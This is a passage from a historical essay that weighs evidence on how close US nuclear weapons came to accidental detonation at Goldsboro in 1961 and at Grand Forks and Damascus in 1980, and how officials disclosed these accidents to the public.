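Leveson and colleagues, who come mostly from engineering, are unimpressed by both theories. They observe that Sagan's "horrendous near-misses" could show either that the country was lucky or that the system was well defended, and that neither school offers a way to tell which. They also think the safety record is a problem for Perrow, because his theory implies a high accident rate for nuclear weapons, yet there had been no accidental detonation in more than 60 years. Perrow could answer that he never said when an accident would happen, but then no number of safe years could count as evidence against his theory.

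Their other objection is that making a system safer need not make it more complex, because engineers can often remove a hazard instead of adding backups against it. Sandia's critics would have agreed. Like Perrow, Peurifoy and Stevens distrusted the existing weapons, but they did not share his fatalism. They spent years pressing for better switches because they believed the switches would work.

Defenders of the safeguards can also say that redundancy worked at Goldsboro, where one barrier held. Sagan later developed his doubts about backups in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, an article about guards at nuclear sites. In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn replied that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no benefit, and said that Sagan acknowledges this. Bunn's point about guards also applies to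 the switches in a bomb.

The critics' evidence is also selective, because nobody writes books about uneventful flights, and some accounts exaggerate. Borrie's own summary of Goldsboro has the bomber "jettison" its bombs, although they came loose as it broke up. It also says that one bomb "began the detonation process", when it had actually gone through most of the arming sequence. Wellerstein had avoided the subject for years because alarmist writers inflated the danger and official ones dismissed it, but Schlosser's research persuaded him that the weapons had been much more dangerous than their confident defenders supposed, though perhaps not as dangerous as some activists claimed.

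Near the end of his book, Sagan wrote that the military commands had done worse than the public knew but better than anyone should reasonably have expected. He attributed their failures to the impossible task of meeting both halves of the always/never demand, not to incompetence.

### Where the two sides part

The two sides disagree about four things that the historical record can help to settle.

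| Point | If the official view is right | If the critics are right |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Even in the worst accidents, a sound barrier prevented a nuclear explosion | The outcome depended on a weak last barrier or on chance |
| Number | The official list includes nearly every accident that mattered | Many dangerous events never reached the list |
| Repair | Officials fixed known faults about as fast as they could, and secrecy made little difference | Secrecy reduced the pressure for repairs, and dangerous weapons stayed in service |
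| Disclosure | Officials withheld what an enemy could use and told the public the rest | The public learned how serious the accidents were only when outsiders forced the records out |

The number of accidents is more mixed evidence than the table suggests. Each additional accident that could have caused a nuclear explosion and didn't makes the safeguards look more reliable per accident, but it also shows that the United States ran the risk more often than it admitted.

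The critics could also be right about luck and wrong about secrecy, or the reverse. The danger might have been real and fairly well known, or the weapons might have been safer than the critics think while officials still hid too much. When the Goldsboro memo made headlines, Michael Krepon, a veteran arms control analyst, wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *Ghosts in the Machine* (2013) that he saw nothing new in the coverage, but he still thought that "plain dumb luck" helped to explain why no bomb had gone off.

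## Goldsboro, 1961: how close a hydrogen bomb came to exploding

One of the two hydrogen bombs that fell near Goldsboro went through almost everything that happens to a bomb dropped on a target. The other fell from too low to produce a nuclear explosion, although diggers later found its arming switch indicator at "arm". Popular accounts often blend the two, which causes some of the confusion about how close the accident came to a nuclear explosion.

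### The breakup

The bomber was a B-52G with eight men aboard, on a 24-hour airborne alert flight off the Atlantic coast, according to This Day in Aviation's *24 January 1961*. Bickelman's *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (1961) gives the fullest early account of what went wrong. Bickelman represented Sandia on a team of investigators who reached Seymour Johnson, the bomber's home base, less than a day after the crash.

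During a refueling, the tanker's crew noticed fuel leaking from the bomber's right wing, and the two aircraft separated. The base told the pilot to stay over the ocean and burn off excess fuel. Then the leak apparently became a major rupture, and the bomber lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in two minutes. The pilot still had full control, so the base called him in to land. At about 10,000 feet he began a simulated landing, the normal check on a damaged aircraft, and lost control, apparently because all or part of a wing had come off. Five of the eight men survived. WTKR's *Newly declassified report details how two nuclear bombs nearly detonated* (2014) reprinted an account in which the co-pilot remembered seeing "three or four other chutes against the glow of the wreckage."

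The survivors said that both bombs were still aboard when they jumped and that every switch was set to "safe". Air Force rules for these flights required a locked and sealed bomb rack, as well as seals on two cockpit controls, the T-249 box and the T-380 readiness switch, the latter meant to involve a second crew member. Safing pins held each bomb's arming rods in place, and a lanyard ran from the pins to the pilots' compartment so that the crew could pull them out before a real attack. As the aircraft broke apart, it pulled the lanyards, and the pins came out of both bombs.

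### What happened inside each bomb

Weapon 1 fell from the rear bomb bay at about 9,000 feet. The holes that had held its safing pins showed no damage, so Bickelman concluded that the pins had slid out lengthwise, much as they would in a deliberate release. The fall then pulled out the arming rods. A small generator sent a pulse that started a low-voltage battery and a timer, and the parachute opened.

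Once the bomb had fallen far enough, switches triggered by air pressure closed and let the battery's current reach the arm/safe switch, which was set to "safe" and blocked it. If the switch had been set to "arm", the current would have reached a rotary switch that connects a high-voltage battery to the firing circuit. The timer ran its full 42 seconds and started the high-voltage battery, but because the rotary switch was still open, the battery's 2,500 volts could not charge the capacitors that fire the detonators. When the bomb landed, a crush switch in its nose closed and sent the signal to fire, but the firing circuit had no charge. The bomb came to rest upright, with its nose 18 inches into the soil and its parachute hanging in the trees.

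Weapon 2 separated from the bomber later. Its timer had run for only 12 to 15 seconds when it hit the ground, so Bickelman estimated that it had fallen freely from about 2,000 to 3,000 feet. He could not explain why its parachute never opened. The bomb broke up and buried itself in a waterlogged field, and cold weather and groundwater slowed the digging so much that he could not examine its parts until Saturday, four days after the crash. Lieutenant Jack ReVelle, who led the bomb disposal team, later recalled his sergeant telling him that the arm/safe switch had been found and was set to "arm."

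The discovery was alarming but misleading. Sandia examined the switch and found that the impact had turned the indicator drum to "arm" but had also torn the rotating contacts loose from their shaft, so the contacts never reached the armed position. The high-voltage battery had not come on either, because the timer had not finished.

| Part of the sequence | Weapon 1 | Weapon 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safing pins and arming rods | Out | Out |
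| Low-voltage battery | On | On |
| Parachute | Opened | Did not open |
| Pressure switches | All contacts closed | Two contacts closed |
| Timer | Ran its full 42 seconds | Stopped after 12 to 15 seconds |
| High-voltage battery | On | Never came on |
| Arm/safe switch | At "safe" | Indicator at "arm", contacts broken and never armed |
| Rotary safing switch | At "safe" | Destroyed |
| Crush switch in the nose | Closed | Crushed |
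| Firing capacitors | No charge | No charge |

Weapon 1 was the dangerous one mostly because its parachute worked, which slowed its fall enough for the 42-second timer to finish. A bomb in free fall from 9,000 feet reaches the ground in about 24 seconds, ignoring air resistance. Weapon 2 would therefore have failed to fire even if it had left the aircraft at the same moment as Weapon 1 and its arm/safe switch had been properly at "arm". The headline of the National Security Archive's 2014 posting describes Weapon 2 as "virtually 'armed'" when it crashed, but the posting's commentary notes that this bomb was not close to detonation.

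### Cores, explosives and megatons

Accounts of the accident conflict on several facts, including whether a nuclear explosion was possible at all. In *Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen*, Hansen described the bombs as "without nuclear capsule", which would have made one impossible. But according to a note on the same page, they were most likely sealed-pit weapons. The 1961 evidence supports the note. Bickelman described how the disposal team made Weapon 1 safe by cutting the tube that joined its gas reservoir to the pit, or core, so the pit must have been in place. Some readers in 2013 also thought the bomb had no core. In *The final switch*, Wellerstein (2013) suggested that they had confused it with a bomb the Air Force lost off Georgia in 1958.

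Sources also conflict on whether the high explosive in Weapon 2 detonated. Brodie wrote in his 1987 history that the bomb "experienced HE [high explosive] detonation upon impact", but according to the Defense Department's 1981 list, no explosion occurred. The list is right. The first people on the scene found a crater 5 feet deep and 9 feet across and assumed that the explosive had gone off. But when diggers reached the bomb's first stage, about 20 feet down, Bickelman judged from the condition and position of the parts that the explosive had not detonated. Brodie may have repeated the early assumption.

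Brodie's mistake is a reason to treat his history with some care, since he wrote it 26 years after the event. He also wrote that the breakup pulled the pin from only one of the bombs, whereas Bickelman found the arming rods out of both. For Weapon 1, however, Brodie's sequence matches the 1961 findings at almost every step.

Early accounts put the yield at 24 megatons. The physicist Ralph Lapp used that figure in his 1962 book *Kill and Overkill*, and in 1981 the Center for Defense Information applied it to each of the two bombs, for a total equal to 3,700 Hiroshimas. Documents released since then put the yield of each bomb at about 4 megatons, and the test of the design produced 3.8. Lapp may have been thinking of the B41, a different American bomb with a yield of around 25 megatons. At 3.8 megatons each, the two bombs together equal about 560 Hiroshimas, using the Center's estimate of 13.5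 kilotons for Hiroshima.

Only one of the two bombs could have gone off, but that would still have been a catastrophe. It would have exploded at ground level, which produces far more fallout than an explosion in the air. Wellerstein estimated that lethal fallout would have covered nearly a thousand square miles, and that hazardous contamination could have covered tens of thousands.

Weapon 2's second stage, which contains enriched uranium, is still in the ground. Searchers dug to about 50 feet without finding it, then gave up. In 1962, the government paid the landowner $1,000 for a permanent right to prevent anyone from digging more than five feet down.

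### How many safeguards failed?

Counts of the safety devices that failed, or of the steps toward detonation that were completed, range from none to six. Daniel Ellsberg, the former Pentagon analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, said that "five of the six safety devices had failed," the Center for Defense Information reported in 1981. In 1983 McNamara, defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, said the bomb had gone through six of the seven steps needed for detonation, according to WWNO's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself*. In his 1969 memo, Parker Jones counted four devices, three of which had been no help. KSL's *Powerful atom bomb dropped on NC in 1961, document says* quotes his tally: "One 'set off' by the fall. Two rendered ineffective by aircraft breakup."

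At the other extreme, Joel Dobson, who published a book about the accident in 2011, wrote in a comment on Wellerstein's post that all of the safety devices had worked exactly as designed. Another commenter, Mark Gubrud, accepted that one device, the pin, had failed.

These people mostly agree about what the parts did, but they disagree about what counts as a safety device and what counts as its failure. The pressure switches were meant to distinguish a falling bomb from one sitting in its bay, and Weapon 1 was falling, so in a narrow sense they worked. Someone who expected them to guard against an accidental drop would say they failed. The pins are a clearer case of failure, because they were supposed to stay in until a crew member pulled them, and they came out when nobody had. By either count, the arm/safe switch was the safeguard that remained.

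A post in the Physics Forums thread *Atom bomb nearly exploded over North Carolina in 1961* disputes even this, arguing that neither bomb was "one step" from detonation because the Mark 39 had two more safety switches, a trajectory-arming switch and a rotary safing switch. The crew also had to complete at least 19 checklist steps before they could pre-arm and drop a bomb.

The trajectory switch in Weapon 1 had already closed all its contacts. The rotary switch was still at "safe", but it got its power through the arm/safe switch and would turn when that power arrived, so it offered no independent protection if the arm/safe switch went to "arm". The checklist protected the bomb against a careless or disobedient crew, but not against a wiring fault.

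### Jones, McNamara and the two wires

Jones wrote his memo in October 1969 to correct a popular account of the accident, probably Lapp's, since one of the errors he noted was an exaggerated yield. If the bomb had exploded, he wrote, it would have been "bad news – in spades". He thought a short circuit to the bomb's "arm" line could credibly occur while an aircraft was breaking up, and that the bomb could then have produced a nuclear blast. He concluded that the Mark 39 "did not possess adequate safety for the airborne-alert role in the B-52" (Lincoln Daily News, 2013).

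Jones is a strong witness because safety was his job, he was writing in secret for colleagues, and he corrected a critic's mistakes while confirming the critic's main point. Still, calling the short circuit "credible" means only that he couldn't rule it out. He gave no probability, and nothing in the 1961 findings indicates that a short had come close to turning the switch in Weapon 1.

McNamara's remark is more vivid but harder to use as evidence. In January 1963, at a meeting of Defense and State Department officials, he argued against giving military commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. According to the notes, which Wellerstein reprints, he mentioned crashes in North Carolina and Texas in which "literally the failure of two wires to cross" had averted a nuclear explosion. He was a politician summarizing an engineering problem to win an argument about something else. But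 his remark fits what Jones wrote six years later about a short circuit, so presumably someone had briefed him along those lines.

McNamara's remark fits the Texas crash less well. Schlosser identifies it as the one near Dyess Air Force Base in November 1958, when a B-47 carrying a Mark 39 caught fire on takeoff and crashed. The bomb's high explosive went off and left a crater 35 feet across. The nuclear risk there was that an uneven blast could produce a nuclear yield, which had little to do with crossed wires. McNamara may have conflated the two accidents, or he may have known something about the Texas bomb that is still secret.

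### Thirty-odd accidental switchings

The history of the ready-safe switch is one reason to take the short circuit seriously. In a film that Sandia made for its own staff in 2010, Sandia engineer Charlie Burks said the switch had been operated inadvertently in "some 30-some incidents". He thought it fortunate that the Goldsboro bombs "were not suffering from that same malady". Brodie had written in 1987 that if Weapon 1's switch had turned by accident before the plane broke up, there would have been a nuclear detonation.

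Gubrud pointed out in a comment on Wellerstein's post that thirty incidents involving the switch, which was the last barrier, mean little until someone compares them with all the hours in which the switches stayed where they should. He thought the comparison would give a low probability, though "not low enough". Nobody seems to have published the figures needed to check.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on them. Suppose that all 30 incidents happened in flight, and that each left its switch at "arm" until landing. The chance that a given bomb was flying with its switch turned is then 30 divided by the number of bomb-flights, counting one bomb on one flight as one:

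| Bomb-flights (assumed) | Chance that the switch had turned |
|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 100,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in a million |

The middle row is roughly the most that airborne alert could have produced. Seventy bombers in the air every day, each with four bombs, for ten years, comes to

70 × 4 × 365 × 10 ≈ 1.02 million.

The true total was surely much lower, because the Air Force seldom had so many bombers in the air and many of them carried fewer bombs. On these assumptions, the switch fell well short of Walske's one-in-a-million standard for accidents, though that standard did not formally cover a stray arming signal. Other assumptions would make the switch look safer. Some of the 30 incidents probably involved bombs on parked aircraft, which would add many safe hours to the comparison, and a crew who noticed a turned switch might have reset it within minutes.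 But the true number of incidents could be higher if crews did not report them all.

Even a perfect count would give only the chance that a bomb's switch had already turned when the aircraft got into trouble. Jones was worried about the breakup itself, with live wires tearing and touching, and a record of uneventful flights is little help in estimating that risk. The relevant cases are bombers that broke up in the air while still connected to bombs of this kind, and Goldsboro provides only two such bombs, both on one aircraft. If a breakup had a one in four chance of turning each switch, and the two switches behaved independently, both would still have stayed at "safe" more than half the time (3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16).

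### Did the bomb work as designed?

Bickelman concluded that the safety features of both bombs had behaved normally and that no hazard had resulted. He called the arm/safe switch on Weapon 1 "the primary safing device", and it had worked.

There is a good argument that people who complain that only one switch prevented an explosion have misunderstood what the other parts were for. Most of the arming steps were bound to go ahead once the bombs fell out of the aircraft. The arm/safe switch was there to register whether the crew meant the bomb to explode. They didn't, and the switch stayed at "safe" while the bomber broke apart around it. In Weapon 2, the impact wrecked the switch but still left its contacts unarmed.

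Brodie noted that any 28-volt direct current could run the switch's motor, whether or not the crew had sent it. The seals on the cockpit controls did not protect against a fault further along the wire, which might be tens of feet long. He asked how anyone could argue that such a current would never reach the wire in a severe accident.

Gubrud guessed from a photograph of the switch that it advanced only on a series of separate pulses, which a short circuit would be unlikely to produce. The guess was reasonable, but it conflicts with Brodie's description of the motor, and Sandia was still experimenting with that kind of switch at the end of the 1960s.

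Another B-52 crash, in California seven weeks after Goldsboro, suggested that an impact could send stray current around a bomb's safety switch. The plane's Mark 39 bombs had a newer switch that was supposed to keep even the low-voltage battery off while set to "safe", but the battery in one of them came on anyway. Military investigators suspected that the impact had caused a random short circuit, which carried the generator's pulse around the switch. This was a different circuit from the one that worried Jones, and the bomb got no further toward detonating.

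Sandia's engineers were less satisfied in 1961 than Bickelman's summary suggests. In the laboratory's more detailed analysis that February, J. M. de Montmollin and W. R. Hoagland agreed that the arm/safe switch had worked as intended. But they found that the pins and lanyards were unreliable in this kind of accident, and they urged a quick change to the bombs.

In the 2010 film, Stevens summed up the dispute by observing that some people could say the bomb had "worked exactly like designed" and others that "all but one switch operated". Both statements are true of Weapon 1. The design left a single barrier in an accident that was bound to happen to some bomber eventually, and the barrier held. That supports the critics on how few safeguards were left, but whether the bomb "nearly exploded" depends on how likely the switch was to turn. A chance of one in ten would mean the country was very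 lucky, while one in 100,000 would make the official view much more convincing. The evidence doesn't seem good enough to choose between those figures, and the officials who kept such bombs in the air in 1961 had no better evidence.

### What the public could know, and when

The Air Force did not try to hide the crash. Tuesday evening's local papers carried its assurance that the bombs were safe, though wire reports also warned people to stay away because of the conventional explosives. The local papers ran human-interest stories for a day, then dropped the subject. Bickelman thought the Air Force had handled public relations very competently.

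The assurance went beyond what anyone knew at the time. By Tuesday evening the disposal team had dealt with Weapon 1, but nobody definitely located Weapon 2 until Friday. On Wednesday morning investigators were still hearing that Weapon 2's high explosive had probably gone off.

In March 1961 *Time* magazine identified the weapons as hydrogen bombs, and members of Congress questioned an officer from the Strategic Air Command about the accident. By 1962 the physicist Lapp had written in his book that "only a single switch" had prevented the bomb from detonating. He was right about the switch, but he got the yield wrong and thought there had been only one bomb. Readers at the time had no document to support his account.

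For the next half century, official and unofficial versions of the accident both circulated. The Goldsboro entry in the 1981 government list has nothing about a switch. When the Center for Defense Information reprinted the list, it added directly below that the entry "does not adequately convey the potential seriousness of the accident", and quoted Lapp and Ellsberg. Readers of the reprint had both versions but no way to tell which to believe.

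Part of the Air Force apparently lost track of the accident. An official 1988 history of the Strategic Air Command describes its alert operation as without incident until 1966. Sagan cited this as evidence of the command's reluctance to acknowledge such problems.

The story was already familiar when the Jones memo appeared. In 2012 North Carolina put up a road marker in the small town of Eureka, near the crash site. The marker, quoted in Lawfare's *How the United States Narrowly Avoided "Nuclear Mishap"*, is titled "Nuclear Mishap" and includes the words "Widespread disaster averted." By 2013, the claim that the bombs came close to detonating had been public for about fifty years. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation has since written that information about how close they came remained classified until that year, which is roughly true of the official documents but not of the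 claim.

The documents then came out in stages. In September 2013 the *Guardian* published the Jones memo, which Schlosser had given it, and Wellerstein posted the Sandia film along with part of Brodie's history. Kelly, in *When the Eastern Seaboard Nearly Became a Fallout Zone*, quotes the newspaper as saying that the government had repeatedly denied that safety flaws in its arsenal had ever put American lives in jeopardy. The memo, written by one of the government's own safety engineers, contradicted those denials. In June 2014 the National Security Archive published the analysis by de Montmollin and Hoagland, with heavy deletions. A much fuller version came out in 2021, together with Bickelman's report, after a request by Government Attic, a website that collects federal records. Sandia had made 21 copies of Bickelman's report in 1961. A stamp on the released copy suggests that the Energy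 Department had found it unclassified in September 2014, seven years before the public saw it.

These releases gave the critics proof, but they also contained information that would have reassured people. They showed that the bombs had about a sixth of the yield Lapp had claimed, that the high explosive in Weapon 2 had not detonated, and that its switch had never been armed, although the indicator showed that it had.

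## Two accidents in one week of September 1980: Grand Forks and Damascus

The public heard about the Goldsboro crash within a day but didn't see proof about the switch until half a century later. One case can't show whether publicity has much to do with how dangerous an accident was. September 1980 offers a better test, because the Strategic Air Command had two serious accidents within four days, under the same secrecy rules. On Monday the 15th, a loaded B-52 burned for about three hours on the ground at Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota. On Thursday an airman dropped a tool in a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, and early on Friday the missile exploded.

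### The fire at Grand Forks

The bomber stood on ground alert with eight short-range nuclear missiles and four B28 hydrogen bombs aboard. When its crew started the engines at about 9 p.m., one engine burst into flames, according to The War Zone's *The Time When A Burning B-52 Nearly Caused A Nuclear Catastrophe*. Investigators later found that mechanics had reassembled a fuel strainer wrongly, which let extra fuel into the engine. The aircraft was fully fueled, and a wing tank kept feeding the fire. Gusts of 26 to 35 miles an hour blew the flames forward, away from the bomb bay. Nobody died, but five people needed treatment for minor injuries or smoke inhalation.

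The weapons still got warm. *January 27* (Nelson, 2023), a short account based partly on Schlosser's book, describes paint bubbling and peeling on the bomb bay while firefighters hosed it down. Calls to the Strategic Air Command and to Boeing, the bomber's manufacturer, produced no useful advice. Then Tim Griffis, a civilian fire inspector who knew the inside of a B-52, crawled through a hatch to the cockpit and switched on the emergency battery. With the power on, the fire suppression handle closed a fuel valve, and the fire went out almost at once. The Air Force gave Griffis its highest civilian award for bravery.

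The public heard little of this. The Air Force insisted there had been no chance of a thermonuclear accident. Nobody had died and only one aircraft was damaged, so reporters had little to follow up. Three days later the Damascus accident took over the headlines.

In 1988 Roger Batzel gave a much more alarming account to a closed hearing of the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee. Batzel directed the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The Seattle Times' *Nearly A Nuclear Disaster*, published in 1991, drew on an edited transcript of the hearing. Batzel said that if the wind had blown the fire into the bomb bay, the high explosive in the warheads would have detonated. He did not expect a thermonuclear blast, but the explosion would have scattered plutonium over about 60 square miles of North Dakota and Minnesota. Some 75,000 people lived within 20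 miles of the base. Senator Dennis DeConcini asked whether he knew this through testing, and Batzel said he did.

Batzel testified that the accident could "in one respect" probably have been worse than Chernobyl, and he seems to have meant the work of cleaning plutonium out of the soil. Retellings often shorten this to "worse than Chernobyl". The affected area would have been much smaller than Chernobyl's, where the first exclusion zone had a radius of 30 kilometers and covered about 1,100 square miles. Palomares is a closer precedent, but the bomber at Grand Forks carried more weapons and stood near a city.

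Batzel was not a neutral witness, because the weapons laboratories had been warning the Defense Department about this missile for more than 15 years and his testimony helped their case. Robert Peurifoy, by then retired from Sandia, confirmed the outline of Batzel's account and called the fire "one of the more risky incidents we faced", but he was also on the laboratories' side. The National Security Archive reports that Stevens's classified history also dealt with design flaws in the missile.

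In January 1983, another B-52 caught fire at Grand Forks. It carried no nuclear weapons, but the fire destroyed the aircraft and killed five maintenance workers. This showed that a whole bomber could burn on the base, so only Batzel's account of what the warheads would have done in such a fire depends on the laboratories' expert judgment.

When reporters asked in 1991, Air Force and Defense Department officials said that crews would have fought the fire more drastically if the wind had been different, but would not discuss the details. Their answer is hard to reconcile with Nelson's account, in which the command had nothing to suggest while the bomber burned. Sending a man in through a hatch finally worked, but that might have been impossible with flames blowing across the fuselage.

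Batzel also ruled out a thermonuclear blast, so his testimony did not contradict the Air Force's original assurance. But that assurance addressed only a nuclear explosion, and the more likely danger was plutonium in the air and soil of a populated area. The wind had prevented this, but a resident could have believed the assurance without knowing that the danger had existed.

Stephen Schwartz, a specialist in American nuclear weapons at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thinks even a nuclear explosion was possible. In a social media post quoted by The War Zone, he wrote that prolonged heat could short-circuit two wires close to the B28's casing, arm the bomb and set it off. Batzel warned about the missiles and did not mention this flaw. One post is weak evidence for such a serious claim, although Sandia's engineers had seen similar failures when they burned weapon parts.

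Luck played a more obvious part at Grand Forks than at Goldsboro, where a safety switch worked as its designers intended. The wind, the hoses and Griffis kept the Grand Forks fire away from the weapons, so the weapons' survival is almost no evidence of how safe they were.

### A dropped socket in Arkansas

The missile at Damascus was a Titan II, one of 18 in Arkansas and 54 in the country. Its W53 warhead had a yield of nine megatons. The missile ran on a liquid fuel and a liquid oxidizer, which explode when they mix, and both of its stages had a separate tank for each.

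On the evening of September 18, two young airmen, David Powell and Jeffrey Plumb, went into the silo to restore the pressure in an oxidizer tank. They had been on duty for more than 11 hours. In PBS Wisconsin's *Command and Control* (2017), a documentary based on Schlosser's book, Powell explains that he had left the required torque wrench in the truck. He used a ratchet instead, as he had for three years before a recent change in the checklist. The socket, which weighed nearly nine pounds, fell off the ratchet, dropped about 70 feet, bounced off the mount under the missile and punctured the first stage's fuel tank.

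Even the missile's crew did not immediately learn what had happened. Powell radioed that he could see a milky white cloud, avoiding the word "fuel" because he didn't want to frighten the missile commander. Rodney Holder, one of the four crew members in the underground control center, remembers that they found out about the hole at least half an hour later.

By then the missile could explode in two ways. A spark could ignite the fuel vapor filling the silo. The leaking tank was also losing the pressure that helped hold the missile up, and if the missile collapsed, an oxidizer tank could rupture and the oxidizer would mix with the fuel.

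### Eight hours of decisions

Colonel John Moser commanded the missile wing from Little Rock and had about three months' experience with the Titan II. He called together a team that included the Air Force's leading expert on the missile, Colonel Ben Scallorn in Louisiana, and executives of the manufacturer in Denver. General Lloyd Leavitt made the main decisions from the Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Omaha. Leavitt was a pilot and, as far as Moser knew, had no background in missiles. There was no checklist for this emergency, and Moser says nobody they kept on alert knew anything about the warhead.

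Every option had a serious drawback. Opening the silo door might let the vapor escape, but if the missile then exploded, the warhead could land almost anywhere. Keeping the four crew members in the control center would risk their lives, but evacuating them would leave nobody to run the equipment. The commanders evacuated them, partly because no one knew whether the control center would survive an explosion.

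The control center did survive. The explosion didn't spill a partly full glass of Coca-Cola left there, according to the National Park Service's *Titan II ICBM Launch Complex 374-7 Site* (2000). Allan Childers, the crew's deputy commander, says that if the crew had stayed, they could have opened every door that the next team had to break through.

Sergeant Jeff Kennedy, one of the wing's best technicians, arrived by helicopter and went down the escape hatch alone, breaking the rule that nobody enters without a partner. He read the tank pressures and came back believing they could still save the missile if they moved immediately. Soon afterwards headquarters took over all decisions, and the men at the site waited for hours.

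The order eventually came to go back in through the main entrance, check the pressures and, if possible, vent a tank. Moser opposed sending anyone in so late but asked for volunteers. At the exhaust duct, the team's vapor meter reached the top of its scale, 250 parts per million. Holder says vapor that concentrated could start to melt their protective suits, and almost anything could ignite it. Scallorn thought it was wrong to continue, but Leavitt told them to keep going.

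Greg Devlin and Rex Hukle broke through the outer door with bolt cutters and a crowbar, then came back as their air ran low. Kennedy and David Livingston took over, found the vapor too thick to see through, and returned to the surface. At about 3 a.m. the missile exploded. Livingston died of his injuries that day, and 21 other people were injured in the explosion or the rescue.

Kennedy said that just before the explosion someone ordered him and Livingston to go down again and turn on an exhaust fan, and that Livingston went. But according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Explosion (1980)*, both men had just sat down at the surface to wait for instructions. The Air Force later blamed Livingston for turning on a fan, but if Kennedy was right, Livingston was obeying an order.

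### Where the warhead landed

The explosion threw the silo's 740-ton door about 600 feet and blew the warhead out of the silo into a ditch. Accounts of how far the warhead traveled range from 100 to 600 feet.

The Encyclopedia of Arkansas's figure of about 100 feet is the warhead's distance from the complex's entry gate, not from the silo. The same may be true of the 30 meters that unnamed sources gave in *N-warhead blown clear*, a 1980 wire report in The Press. The Center for Defense Information wrote in 1981 that the explosion "catapulted the warhead 600 feet." According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Explosive era*, former Titan II commander Ken Grunewald told a tour group that the distance was 200 feet, but he had spent the night of the accident at headquarters in Nebraska.

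The best witness is Colonel Jimmie Gray, who found the warhead. The Arkansas Leader's 2013 report on Schlosser's book put the ditch 200 yards (600 feet) from the silo. The evidence from 1980 fits that distance better than 100 feet. A neighboring county's sheriff learned from military radio that the warhead had gone several hundred feet, and a man at the scene said over the radio that it was "not even up close." About 600 feet from the silo is the most likely figure, though 100 feet from the gate could also be right if the gate was several hundred feet from the silo. The larger number might have come from confusion with the door, which landed 625 feet away.

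### What the Air Force would say

Moser's officers could not tell local officials or residents that the missile had a warhead, because the policy was to neither confirm nor deny it. Moser thought the policy ridiculous but followed it. His vice commander, Colonel Ryan, gave the standard answer even to Vice President Walter Mondale, who was in Hot Springs, Arkansas, for a speech. Mondale then telephoned Harold Brown, the defense secretary.

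Governor Bill Clinton had to rely on the same assurances as everyone else. He told the television host Tom Brokaw that all anyone could do about the risk of a nuclear explosion was trust the experts, who said there had never been a danger.

Gus Anglin, the sheriff of Van Buren County, had to decide how many people to evacuate. Before the explosion he walked to the fence and asked whether he should start, and two armed guards assured him that everything was under control. In 501 Life's *Titan II anniversary*, Anglin recalled that the Pentagon asked him not to get anybody excited, and that he heard every 30 minutes that the pressure was coming down. He didn't believe it, because he thought the Air Force had lied to him about earlier leaks. In 1978 an oxidizer leak at the same silo had sent a toxic cloud across the highway and made Anglin and others ill. He cleared a larger area than officials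 requested, and about 1,400 people left their homes.

The false reassurances concerned the missile. Warning that it might explode would not have revealed anything about a warhead, but reporters waiting on the highway did not get that warning either. Steve Taylor of the *Arkansas Democrat* called the explosion "an absolute surprise."

### What reporters found out anyway

On Thursday evening an airman privately warned Skip Rutherford, an aide to Senator David Pryor, by telephone. Rutherford told people in Hot Springs to prepare for an explosion. He added that the Air Force would say things were under control.

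By dawn on Friday, the Little Rock television station KATV was reporting that a senior Pentagon official had confirmed there was a warhead. KUAF's *Revisiting the 1980 Damascus Titan II Missile Disaster 45 years later* (2025) reproduces the broadcast. The Strategic Air Command still refused to confirm the warhead's presence for days, even after other defense officials had, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *No danger from Titan warhead seen by US Defense Department*.

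Other facts came from the Air Force's radio, which was not secure. Anyone with a scanner could hear information that the colonels were withholding from the sheriff. A shopkeeper in the nearby town of Clinton found the frequency, and Sid King, who managed the local station, heard the searchers say that they could not find "the unit". A radio hobbyist also recorded the traffic and gave a cassette to KATV, which broadcast it. On the tape, a man describes the warhead lying exposed in the ditch. He worries that a passing aircraft will photograph it and asks whether to cover it with a tarp.

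At a briefing, an officer at first would not explain how the leak had started. When Carol Griffee of the *Arkansas Gazette* asked him whether the airman had dropped the wrench, he said yes.

On Sunday Brown said on television that the warhead had never been outside the Air Force's "security control". For some time after the explosion, searchers did not know where it was, though he may have been right if he meant that no outsider could have taken it. A congressional inquiry later recommended better communication with local officials and a change to the policy of neither confirming nor denying after an accident.

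### Could the warhead have exploded?

Officials were most confident that there would be no nuclear explosion. Hans Mark, the secretary of the Air Force, said that a warhead could explode only after a carefully arranged series of events, and that even a worse fire was more likely to interrupt the series than to complete it. A Pentagon official who had worked on designing nuclear explosives guaranteed to reporters that the weapons could not go off under "any conceivable accidental circumstances."

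By 1980, Sandia's safety engineers no longer believed that. In the documentary, Stevens says that fire could set off small electrically fired charges inside a warhead "in a random way." Peurifoy says he could not in good conscience swear that the 20,000 or 25,000 weapons in the stockpile were adequately safe. Schlosser counts the Titan II's warhead among the vulnerable ones.

Some of these doubts were public before Schlosser's book. In 1991 The Seattle Times reported the laboratories' fears about the short-range missile and noted that fewer than 10 percent of American warheads had a fire-resistant core. But the public did not learn until 2013 that Sandia's own safety experts had similar doubts about the warhead that landed in the ditch at Damascus.

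Peurifoy flew to Damascus after the explosion, afraid that the warhead might be armed. He learned only after landing that it had no source of power, and he then judged the risk of a nuclear detonation to be "approximately zero."

This is the strongest evidence for the official assurance because it comes from one of the system's leading critics. But it applies to the warhead as Peurifoy found it, so it matters when the power was lost. If the warhead had no usable power all night, Mark's conclusion was right from the start. If the explosion tore the power source away, the accident itself helped make the warhead safe, as an earlier one had in South Dakota in 1964. In that accident, a Minuteman missile's warhead section fell 75 feet to the silo floor, and the impact ripped out the part containing the batteries, according to the official summary reprinted by the Center for Defense Information.

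The W53 also withstood an explosion that destroyed the silo. Its high explosive did not detonate, and searchers found no leak of radioactive material. Air Force investigators rated its performance highly. But Sandia's engineers were especially worried about heat, and the explosion threw the warhead clear of the burning silo. Its survival is therefore better evidence about how it would respond to a violent blow than to a long fire.

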